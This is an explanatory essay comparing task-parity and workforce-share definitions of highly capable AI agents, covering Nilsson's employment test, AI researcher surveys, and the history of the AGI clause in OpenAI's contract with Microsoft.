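# Defining Highly Capable AI Agents by Task Parity with Software Engineers or by Share of the Workforce Replaceable

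## What a definition of a highly capable AI agent must settle

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or filling in web forms, with little human supervision between steps. A coding system that reads a bug report, finds the fault, rewrites the program and tests the repair is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question and stops is not. The term's boundaries are unclear, and Bent (2025) argues in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* that language models have worsened an old ambiguity, harming both evaluation and policy. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a single system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, and "agentic AI" generally for several such agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it over long periods.

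The most useful practical definition of an agent may be the one in the 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 products compiled by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities. The Index counts a system as an agent if it works with minimal oversight, plans its way towards high-level goals, acts directly on the world through software tools, and handles loosely specified instructions across related tasks. These requirements are fairly low. Part of the planning requirement, for instance, is using a tool three or more times without human help. Many mediocre systems qualify, so "highly capable" needs a separate threshold.

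For years the usual name for that line was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with human breadth of ability. The term's vagueness did little harm while such AI was far off. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, points out that if AI had improved evenly, it might have met all the rival definitions of AGI at about the same time. But it has improved unevenly, and serious people have announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. Even sharing a definition doesn't help much. The policy writer Dean Ball judged that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit.

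Forecasters cannot score predictions under those conditions. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Nobody can mark that prediction right or wrong as it stands. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns it into a list of what AI would be able to automate: AI research itself, the remote part of scientific research at any one company in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

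Contract drafters have even less room for vagueness, because if money or rights depend on the arrival of AGI, a judge or an expert panel must be able to determine whether it has arrived. Safety teams want to define a level of capability at which stricter precautions begin, especially for AI research, because AI that builds better AI could speed up everything else. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is too limited to measure or forecast progress in automating AI research. Public knowledge of this progress depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

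A definition of a highly capable AI agent needs to be operational, meaning that it specifies what observation would settle whether such an agent exists. Most candidates belong to one of two families. Under a *task parity* definition, AI is highly capable once it does a stated set of tasks at least as well as a stated group of humans, often software engineers. For example, Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* proposes the milestone of AI independently completing a software project that would take a skilled programmer a given amount of time, adjustable from one hour to a month. Under a *workforce-share* definition, AI is highly capable once it could do, or does, a stated fraction of jobs, tasks or paid work. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* uses a simple version, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50%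 by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

The families overlap. To count the jobs that AI can do, someone must first decide what doing each job amounts to, and that is a parity judgement. A workforce-share threshold is therefore a large set of parity tests with a rule for adding up the results.

### Five choices

A definition of either kind must specify which humans the AI is compared with. Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?* that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists. Specialists also vary widely. Redwood Research compares AI with an engineer who has the right skills but no special knowledge of the task. An AI that matches this engineer may still fall far short of one who has worked in the same codebase for three years and would finish much sooner.

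The choice of tasks can matter more than anything else in the definition. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy to check and the tasks need little original thinking. It puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit under 30%. AI could therefore meet a definition based on easily checked programming years before it meets one based on research, though both definitions could be described as matching software engineers at their work.

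Using real work as the test set creates another problem, which Second Thoughts calls self-pollution. Suppose the milestone is the share of open requests on public software projects that AI can resolve. As soon as AI can handle one type of request, people use it to clear those requests, and the ones still open are those AI can't do. The score stays near zero however good AI becomes. Job descriptions similarly shift towards the work AI can't do. Freezing the list of tasks at some date avoids this, but the test may then measure a job that people no longer do.

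A definition that uses a fraction must also say what it is a fraction of. In MIT's *The Iceberg Index*, a score of 12% for an occupation means that the skills in which AI shows technical ability account for 12% of that occupation's wage value. The paper states that this does not mean 12% of jobs, and that the index does not predict job losses. Fortune (2025) nonetheless reported the national figure, 11.7% of wage value or about $1.2 trillion in pay, as AI being able to do work equal to nearly 12% of US jobs. An AI that can do an eighth of everybody's work might not be able to replace anyone, while one that can do all the work of an eighth of the workforce could replace about 19 million of the 151 million workers in the index. Weighting by pay also changes the result. In an office with one manager paid $300,000 and four clerks paid $50,000 each, an AI that could do only the manager's job would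 cover 20% of the staff and 60% of the wages.

Definitions that say what an AI "can" do usually leave cost, speed and reliability unstated. An AI that does a day's work for ten times a human's wage is able to do the job but will never be hired for it. The required reliability matters just as much. The standard measure here is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated reliability. Extrapolating in late 2025 from tests by the evaluation group METR, Redwood Research projected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks about half the time and 3-hour tasks about 80% of the time. Both figures describe the same hypothetical system, so requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% reduces its time horizon to less than a fifth.

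A definition must also settle whether to measure *capability*, what an AI system could do if people used it, or *deployment*, what they actually use it for. Anthropic compared the two in March 2026. According to older ratings, a language model, sometimes with extra software, could at least double the speed of tasks that make up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations. Actual work-related use of Claude covered 33%, weighted by the time workers spend on each task and with half credit where the AI only assists. The raters considered authorising drug refills for pharmacies fully feasible, but that task did not appear in the usage data. This estimate of the gap is rough because the ratings reflect models of early 2023 and the usage comes from one company's products. Still, the choice of measure matters for a threshold of, say, half of all computing work, which AI would have passed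 long ago on capability but would not be close to reaching on deployment.

### One job and three numbers

For example, one proposal from an online forum begins with a list of cognitively difficult jobs, such as lawyer, doctor, speechwriter, chief executive, engineer, scientist, accountant, trader, consultant and venture capitalist. A job on the list is *automatable* once a publicly accessible AI service lets an equally skilled person do it just as well in under 25% of the time a specialist used to take, or lets someone with little training do it in about the time the specialist used to take. The proposer predicted that over 75% of the listed jobs would become automatable within 75% of the time remaining until a single superhuman AGI, but admitted that all three numbers were arbitrary.

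If AI helps with a share *s* of an accountant's hours and saves a fraction *r* of the time on those hours, the whole job takes 1 − *s* × *r* of the time it took before. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated from 100,000 conversations that its own help cut the time for a task by about 80%, which makes *r* about 0.8. A task done in 20% of the old time meets the 25% threshold, but the whole job meets it only if AI helps with at least about 94% of the hours. If the threshold were half the old time, about 63% of the hours would be enough.

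Even that is generous, because the estimate leaves out the time people spend checking and repairing Claude's work outside the chat. Randomised trials, some with older models, typically found smaller savings. The largest saving Anthropic lists is 56%. At that rate, an accountant who used AI for every hour of work would still need 44% of the old time, so the job could never qualify. Anthropic also warns that the tasks AI speeds up least may become bottlenecks that limit overall output.

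Accountants who use generative AI have fallen well short of the threshold. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied such accountants, and MIT Sloan reports that they shifted about 8.5% of their time from data entry to tasks like client communication and quality checks. If they had cut that time from their working hours instead, the job would have taken 91.5% of its old hours. They also closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, but that is a saving in calendar time, not labour. Murray (2025) describes them using the gains to support more clients. Accounting therefore counts as "not automatable" at both the 25% and 50% thresholds. It could still count as automatable under the clause about untrained people, even while humans put in as many hours as before.

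The other two numbers don't change whether the accountant's job counts as automatable, only how that affects the prediction. With just the ten named jobs, "over 75%" means at least eight, so the prediction can come true even if the accountant's job fails the test. At 95%, all ten must pass, so that one failure would make the prediction false. The other number sets the deadline at three quarters of the time until superhuman AGI. If the accountant's job becomes automatable in five years and superhuman AGI arrives in six, the deadline is four and a half years and the job misses it. If the proposer had written 90%, the deadline would be nearly five and a half years and the job would meet it.

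The choice of definition matters more now than it did when advanced AI was half a century off. If two milestones are three years apart, choosing the later one barely changes a forecast of fifty years, but it turns a forecast of two years into one of five. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Her own test of fully automated AI research is that firing a leading company's whole technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, a threshold she too calls pretty arbitrary.

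### Whether the measure tracks the danger

A definition can be testable and still test the wrong thing. A measure has *validity* if it tracks what people care about, and measures designed for humans are prone to lose validity when applied to AI. Davis explains why in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*. Examiners design tests to tell humans apart, so they take for granted whatever all humans share, such as common sense or some awareness of one's own ignorance. A person who passes the bar exam very probably has those as well, but an AI that passes may not. *Second Thoughts* notes that GPT-4 passed the exam while lacking the memory and the grasp of facts that practising law requires.

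Workplace measures can also mislead. The share of code that AI writes, for example, can overstate how far AI has taken over programming. Anthropic's engineers reported a speed-up of only 20–40% in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code they committed, according to Redwood Research. Benchmarks built from realistic job tasks are a more careful attempt, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) likens relying on them to searching under the streetlight, where it is easiest to look.

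The validity of a threshold meant to warn of risk depends on timing, and AI may meet the threshold too early or too late. The danger may come first. Todd thinks AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. A government waiting until AI could do 90% of knowledge work would then still be waiting while AI progress accelerated. Cotra similarly argues that AI systems might plausibly gain lasting control of the world while humans still did key physical work for them, so safety measures should not wait until AI can manage without people.

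AI may also meet the threshold without posing the danger. A bookkeeping service, a contract reader and a diagnostic tool could together push one profession after another below the 25% line, even if none of them could pursue a plan of its own. The forum prediction was that most of the listed jobs would fall below it this way well before any single superhuman agent existed. Thresholds based on deployment have another source of false alarms because, as Second Thoughts observes, some firms will replace workers with AI that isn't ready. A false alarm does less harm than a missed danger, but fewer people will defend a policy after it has been triggered unnecessarily.

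Small wording choices can determine how a definition is likely to fail. The forum proposal counts only "publicly accessible" services. This lets outsiders check whether the definition has been met, but it would exclude an AI company's best model if the company kept it in-house and used it for AI research.

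## The employment test and the expert surveys: all tasks or all jobs

### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist, proposed a workforce-share definition called the employment test. As the Foresight Institute quotes it, AI programs pass by doing the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and the measure of progress is "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs according to his 2008 lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. His examples include computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, roofer's helper, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to call the test far too difficult, but argued that human-level AI must mean being able to do all of these jobs, because humans do them.

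He meant the employment test to replace the Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges who converse with it cannot tell it from a person. Many researchers were already dissatisfied with the Turing test. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford called it a burden that damaged the field's reputation, and Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, reports complaints that it was too oriented to language and not grounded in the physical world. The employment test answers the second complaint by including physical jobs such as dishwasher and roofer's helper. It also gives a score that can rise gradually, say from 5% to 10%, where the Turing test gives only a pass or a fail, and it doesn't depend on a single skill. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that in 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring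 machines very close to ultra-intelligence. Machines surpassed the best human players about twenty years later without reaching general intelligence.

Hayes and Ford also objected that human-level AI is a poor goal because human cognition is not in short supply. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, replied that people are expensive even when they are plentiful, so employers will always want machines that can do what they now pay humans to do. He also expected scientists to keep building models of the brain to understand it.

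Nilsson wanted researchers to pass the test by building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than by tackling one job at a time, because builders cannot foresee everything a worker will have to do. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopts this proposal, from the abstract of his 2005 article, as a goal for the field. In 1996 Nilsson had set the challenge of an office robot that would run errands for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming, and he doubted that anyone could write programs in advance for all the tasks the occupants would think of. Adams and colleagues give the later example of IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011 but would have needed significant reprogramming for insurance or call-centre work. They compare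 this to operating on a person's brain for each new sort of task.

However, the score does not reflect this preference, because a thousand programs that each do one job get the same score as one system that has learned a thousand jobs. The difference matters to anyone who wants a warning of dangerous AI, since only the single system is likely to learn another job without an engineer's help. The score also gives geographers and retail salespeople equal weight, although far more people work in retail sales.

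MIRI points out that Nilsson relaxed the test to require only that people have the capability to automate a job, not that they have done it, partly because many jobs will vanish, as the making of buggy whips did. That capability then has to be checked in another way. MIRI suggests a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence, but admits that probably no human could pass a long list of them. This brings back the problem of giving AI exams designed for people. Davis adds that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over a person's part in it. For example, a hotel with self-service check-in doesn't need an AI receptionist, however good. Human-level ability may therefore be a poor measure of how useful an AI is.

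### Two questions about nearly the same event

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about the top end of Nilsson's scale. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI when machines would match a typical human at most professions. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, used the same definition, and the corresponding dates were 2061 for AI experts, 2065 for robotics experts and 2039 for readers of a news website. Müller and Bostrom's largest group came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and Walsh suspected that such people lean towards early dates.

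Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, started from Müller and Bostrom's definition and made it harder to meet. In 2016 they contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 responded. Most answered a question about *high-level machine intelligence*, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group answered one about *full automation of labour*, which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can "accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both definitions are stricter than Nilsson's, because Nilsson required only acceptable work and set no condition on cost.

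Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves, so the "50% date" is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. That date was 45 years away for all tasks and 122 years away for all jobs (rounded to 120 in the paper's abstract).

The team repeated the survey in 2022 and in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers at six venues (15% of those the team reached). The gap remained in this version, even though both definitions included instructions to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

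| Survey | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All jobs, 10% chance | All jobs, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

A planner in 2023 would have expected to have 24 years to prepare based on the tasks figure alone, or 93 based on the jobs figure alone. But the two 10% dates that year were only ten years apart, so for someone guarding against early arrival, the choice of wording matters less than the headline dates suggest.

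Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for all tasks moved one year earlier, and over the next fourteen months it moved another thirteen years earlier. Over the same two periods, the date for all jobs moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, though some of that swing may be noise because only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

These figures are now three years old. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still lists 2047 as the last in its series of survey medians. It also describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly. Such a panel can show whether individuals have changed their minds, whereas the average from a new sample may shift only because different people replied. The wording of the questions still matters, since answers about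 tasks alone would not show what the panel's members think about jobs.

### What could explain the gap

A job is either a bundle of tasks or one large task, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues call the survey result surprising and say they do not know what explains it.

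Grace and colleagues assigned the two questions at random, so the gap between the answers cannot be explained by different sorts of people answering each question. Opinions did vary between groups. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. The gap between the two questions has also appeared in all three surveys, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

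The other is a framing effect in how people state a forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. Both methods estimate the same probabilities over time, yet in 2023 asking for the year put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, while asking for the chance put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which is more accurate. This effect cannot have produced the gap between tasks and jobs, because Grace and colleagues used both methods for both questions and weighted them equally. It does show that a change of wording alone can double the forecast time to a 50% chance.

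Several other explanations remain, and the survey cannot separate them because the two questions were presented differently. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents answered the jobs question, but not the tasks question, after estimating dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers and naming an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people read the jobs question as requiring adoption, despite the instruction, or thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, but respondents were not asked how they had understood the wording.

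Other evidence makes some of these explanations less likely, including the missing assumption about science. Suppose respondents thought that, without disruption, machines had an 80% chance of doing every job by 2116. To arrive at the 50% they gave, they would need to put the chance of a serious disruption at 37.5% if disruption ruled out automation altogether, and higher if it didn't. They may have been that pessimistic, but one missing sentence seems unlikely to account for so large a difference.

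The forecasts for AI researchers count against both the adoption and the physical-work explanations. In 2016, the median estimate for automating that job was 80 years among respondents from Europe, 109 among those from Asia and 124 among those from North America, all far longer than the 45 years estimated for every task. AI research involves little manual labour, and AI companies would hardly wait decades to adopt a machine that did it better and more cheaply. In 2023, when respondents named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, they chose computer and mathematical occupations more often than any other category, including healthcare.

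Perhaps thinking about particular jobs makes automation seem further off. Walsh's survey partly tests this, because his respondents sorted 70 occupations by their risk of automation before giving a date for machines that could do most professions. The AI experts still said 2061, the same year that Grace's 2016 respondents gave for every task, so neither the word "professions" nor a long list of jobs was enough to push the date into the next century. However, Walsh asked about *most* professions and a *typical* human, which is an easier milestone, and he did not first ask people to name the job that would take longest to automate. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for "all occupations" than someone who reads "every task" without a particular example in mind.

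The remaining possible explanation is that researchers think a job contains more than its tasks. When people read "task", they may imagine a discrete item, such as translating a page or sorting images. When they read "AI researcher", they may imagine a colleague who decides what is worth doing and notices when it has gone wrong. If so, the 2047 date is for a narrower achievement than the definition describes, and the jobs date is closer to what respondents believe about replacing people. Grace and colleagues could test this fairly simply by asking some people about all jobs without the preceding questions, asking others about all tasks after those questions, and giving half of each group the assumption about science. Until someone does this, neither date should be called the expert forecast for human-level AI.

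### How the task forecasts have fared

The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades by 2026. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and teachers were soon receiving essays written with it. The same respondents expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee in 5.6 years, or around the start of 2022. In late 2023, researchers still expected this to happen sometime in the next ten years.

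Researchers have since moved their forecasts for mathematics earlier. In 2016 respondents expected AI to be able to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals in 43 years, or about 2059. In 2023 they expected this in 22 years, or 2045. Most of that change had come by 2022. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the forecast hardly moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the date for all tasks moved thirteen years earlier. The 2016 respondents also thought AI would need about 34 years, until 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad is a different contest, for school pupils, but the result makes 2050 look much too late for the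 Putnam.

The researchers' forecasts were too early for laundry and seem to have been too late for contest mathematics, which is closer to their own work. This is some reason to doubt their view that jobs like theirs will be among the last to be automated. They could still be right, because a contest problem is precisely stated and has a known solution, while much of a researcher's job is deciding which problems are worth working on.

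## OpenAI's definition of AGI and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI attached obligations, and later a great deal of money, to a phrase similar to "every task" in Grace and colleagues' surveys, whose respondents faced no consequences for reading it loosely. The OpenAI Charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. In 2019 OpenAI used almost the same definition in a contract with Microsoft, where it determined how long Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology.

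### What the wording leaves open

The Charter sets a workforce-share threshold of "most", but anyone applying it would first have to define nearly every word in its definition.

The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how much human supervision is allowed. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* interprets it to mean that the AI must be able to work without a person directing every action. An AI that drafts contracts would meet that requirement even if a lawyer had to approve each one, though the firm would still need its lawyers. A stricter reading might require that nobody check the AI's work, but few junior employees would meet that standard.

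"Outperform" is a higher standard than Nilsson's acceptable work, but unlike the survey definitions, the Charter's definition doesn't mention cost. An AI that keeps accounts as accurately as a bookkeeper for a hundredth of the price outperforms the bookkeeper only if price counts as part of performance. The Charter also doesn't specify whether the humans are average people or specialists.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be half of all tasks, working hours or wages. Careful readers can change this part of the definition by accident. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* discusses systems that outperform most humans, which applies "most" to people instead of work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, recalls a definition that required AI to do *all* economically valuable work, but only as well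 as humans. That version is harder to meet because it covers all the work, but easier because AI doesn't have to outperform humans.

"Economically valuable" doesn't exclude manual work, so an AI that works only through a computer can't qualify unless most economically valuable work is computer work. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers unpaid work, such as caring for a parent at home. Reuters says the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and asks whether anyone could measure the AI's performance if legal or ethical concerns had slowed its use.

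The Charter also doesn't say which year's prices to use, and the choice could reverse the result. Suppose the work an AI later learns to do earned 60% of all pay in 2018. At 2018 prices, the AI passes. But work becomes cheaper once a machine can do it. If the price of that work falls by three quarters and nothing else changes, its value drops from 60 to 15, and the total drops from 100 to 55. The AI then does 27% of economically valuable work and fails, though its abilities haven't changed. Fixing prices at their 2018 level would prevent this, but the test would go out of date, as a fixed list of tasks would.

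### The clause from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power and didn't want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person. This is a far higher standard than the Charter's, because most economically valuable work doesn't need a world expert.

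The contract itself uses the Charter's definition with one real change. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the 36-page agreement, which became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The agreement replaces the Charter's "systems" with "a highly autonomous system". Read literally, the singular makes the test harder to pass, because it rules out the collection of single-job programs that could pass Nilsson's employment test.

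According to OpenAI's website, as quoted by Fortune (2024), the company's board would determine when it had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences excluded such a system. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed in court that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI.

This let one party decide a question on which it stood to gain. Field (2025) points out in *OpenAI has an AGI problem* that OpenAI had an obvious incentive to announce AGI as soon as possible and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had an equally obvious one to slow the process down. OpenAI also had a financial incentive to declare AGI. By early 2026 it was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters, and those payments would essentially end with AGI. VentureBeat had already published warnings in 2023 that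 such a vague definition could lead to disputes between the companies.

The companies' 2023 agreement added a financial test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, according to documents that The Information obtained in 2024 and that Willison quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, and those caps came to about $100 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft targeted a similar sum, $92 billion, on investments of about $13 billion. The test therefore more or less ensured that Microsoft would keep its licence until its investment could pay off.

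The new version was easier to test because profits can be measured, but the test still relied on a forecast. It depended on whether the systems *could* generate $100 billion, and the reported wording gives no period for this. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* also describes the profit test as an addition to the Charter-style definition. If so, meeting it would not have been enough, and the companies could still have argued about "most economically valuable work" afterwards. In practice the number worked as a veto for Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money, did not expect an annual profit until 2029, and would have struggled to show that AGI had arrived before then.

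The profit test also has little to do with what an AI can do. A popular chatbot that earned $10 billion a year for ten years would pass even if it couldn't replace a single worker. An AI that could do every job might fail if competitors sold something just as good and drove the price down to the cost of electricity. A company that kept a dangerous system in-house to do AI research might earn nothing from it for some time.

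In October 2025 the companies changed the terms so that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Neither company explained how it would choose the experts, and OpenAI declined to give Field any details. The panel removed the worst conflict of interest but didn't make the definition any clearer, since its members would still have had to decide what "most" and "outperform" meant. It could also act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, so no level of capability would have triggered the clause if OpenAI had stayed silent.

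The October deal also reduced what depended on the answer, and a further deal in April 2026 removed most of what was left.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or 2030 if sooner | Not mentioned in the announcement |
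| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |

After October, Microsoft had reasons both to want and not to want an early declaration of AGI. It still stood to lose the revenue share and its exclusive rights. But it had also won the right to pursue AGI itself, and if it used OpenAI's technology to do so, its models would be subject to limits on computing power until OpenAI's declaration. This was probably a weak reason to want an early declaration, because the limits were well above the size of the systems that leading companies were then training.

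The same restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. The profit test seems unlikely to have survived this in its reported form, because there was no longer a maximum for Microsoft to be owed. Yet in February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investment from Amazon and others, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). They did not give the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel would apply the Charter's wording, the $100 billion test or both.

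Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague early versions of these bonds led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, and the industry moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. OpenAI and Microsoft eventually chose a fixed date, which is easy to verify but doesn't measure AI progress. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, the revenue-share payments run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

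### Whether Claude Opus 4.5 met the definition

The expert panel never had to settle a public case, but the argument over Claude Opus 4.5 in the winter of 2025–26 suggests how one might have gone. Dean Ball, who thought the model met OpenAI's definition, had been using coding agents heavily. According to Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*, in one month he used them to automate his invoices and his search for state bills on AI, build simulations of water systems, run a chain of data collection and analysis on manufacturing policy, and train a model to predict US corn yields.

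Many technology commenters had reached the same view by the end of 2025. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) traces their excitement to updates to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that let it finish complex tasks more reliably and with much less supervision. On this view, the updates mattered mainly because most work at a computer can be done by writing and running code, so a good enough coding agent can do general office work.

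Ball's list is good evidence that the agents can do many kinds of tasks. It's weaker evidence that they can work autonomously, because he chose the projects, judged the results himself, and still read any bill he planned to write about. The list also covers only what the agents could do for one policy writer with a talent for finding uses for them, and most work in an economy is quite different from his.

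Cotra's objection that the model could not run a vending machine at a profit does little on its own to show that the model falls short of the Charter's definition, since an AI can fail at one job and still outperform humans at most others. It is better evidence that the model falls short of the definition she quotes from Wikipedia, which requires AI to match humans at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. She gives a stronger, more general reason in a footnote in Planned Obsolescence. AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, so they did worse on long, open-ended projects even where they beat experts at one-off tasks. She did not think better prompts or software around the model would fix this. Those weaknesses would affect any job in which a worker is more useful after six months than on the first day, which is probably most jobs. Todd similarly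 judged the models of early 2026 superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others.

Cotra seems to have been right about Opus 4.5, given the Charter's wording. "Most economically valuable work" includes long projects as well as nursing and roofing, and Ball's reading works only if the definition covers only short tasks at a computer. But she did not think the point was worth much argument. She wrote that people can interpret phrases like "virtually all" in massively different ways, and she proposed a different milestone, a population of AI systems that could sustain itself without any humans.

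If Ball was right, Anthropic had reached AGI before OpenAI. Under its Charter, OpenAI would then have had to decide whether Anthropic was the kind of safety-conscious project it had promised to stop competing with, but OpenAI continued to compete.

### OpenAI's use of the term since April 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new definition since the clause ended. The Charter was still online in June 2026 with its 2018 wording. In *Our principles*, published the day before the April deal, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026) restated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but did not define AGI. In October 2025, he had said that the term was "hugely overloaded" and that a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was more useful than a definition that tried to satisfy everyone. In May 2026, he was using "AGI" for something that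 speeds up research, helps companies and assists individuals with their own goals, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to 'increase efforts on developing personal AGI'*.

A second definition, in circulation for years, appears in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition does not mention work or its value. The Next Web (2026) gave it as OpenAI's definition when the company launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, while Business Standard used the Charter's.

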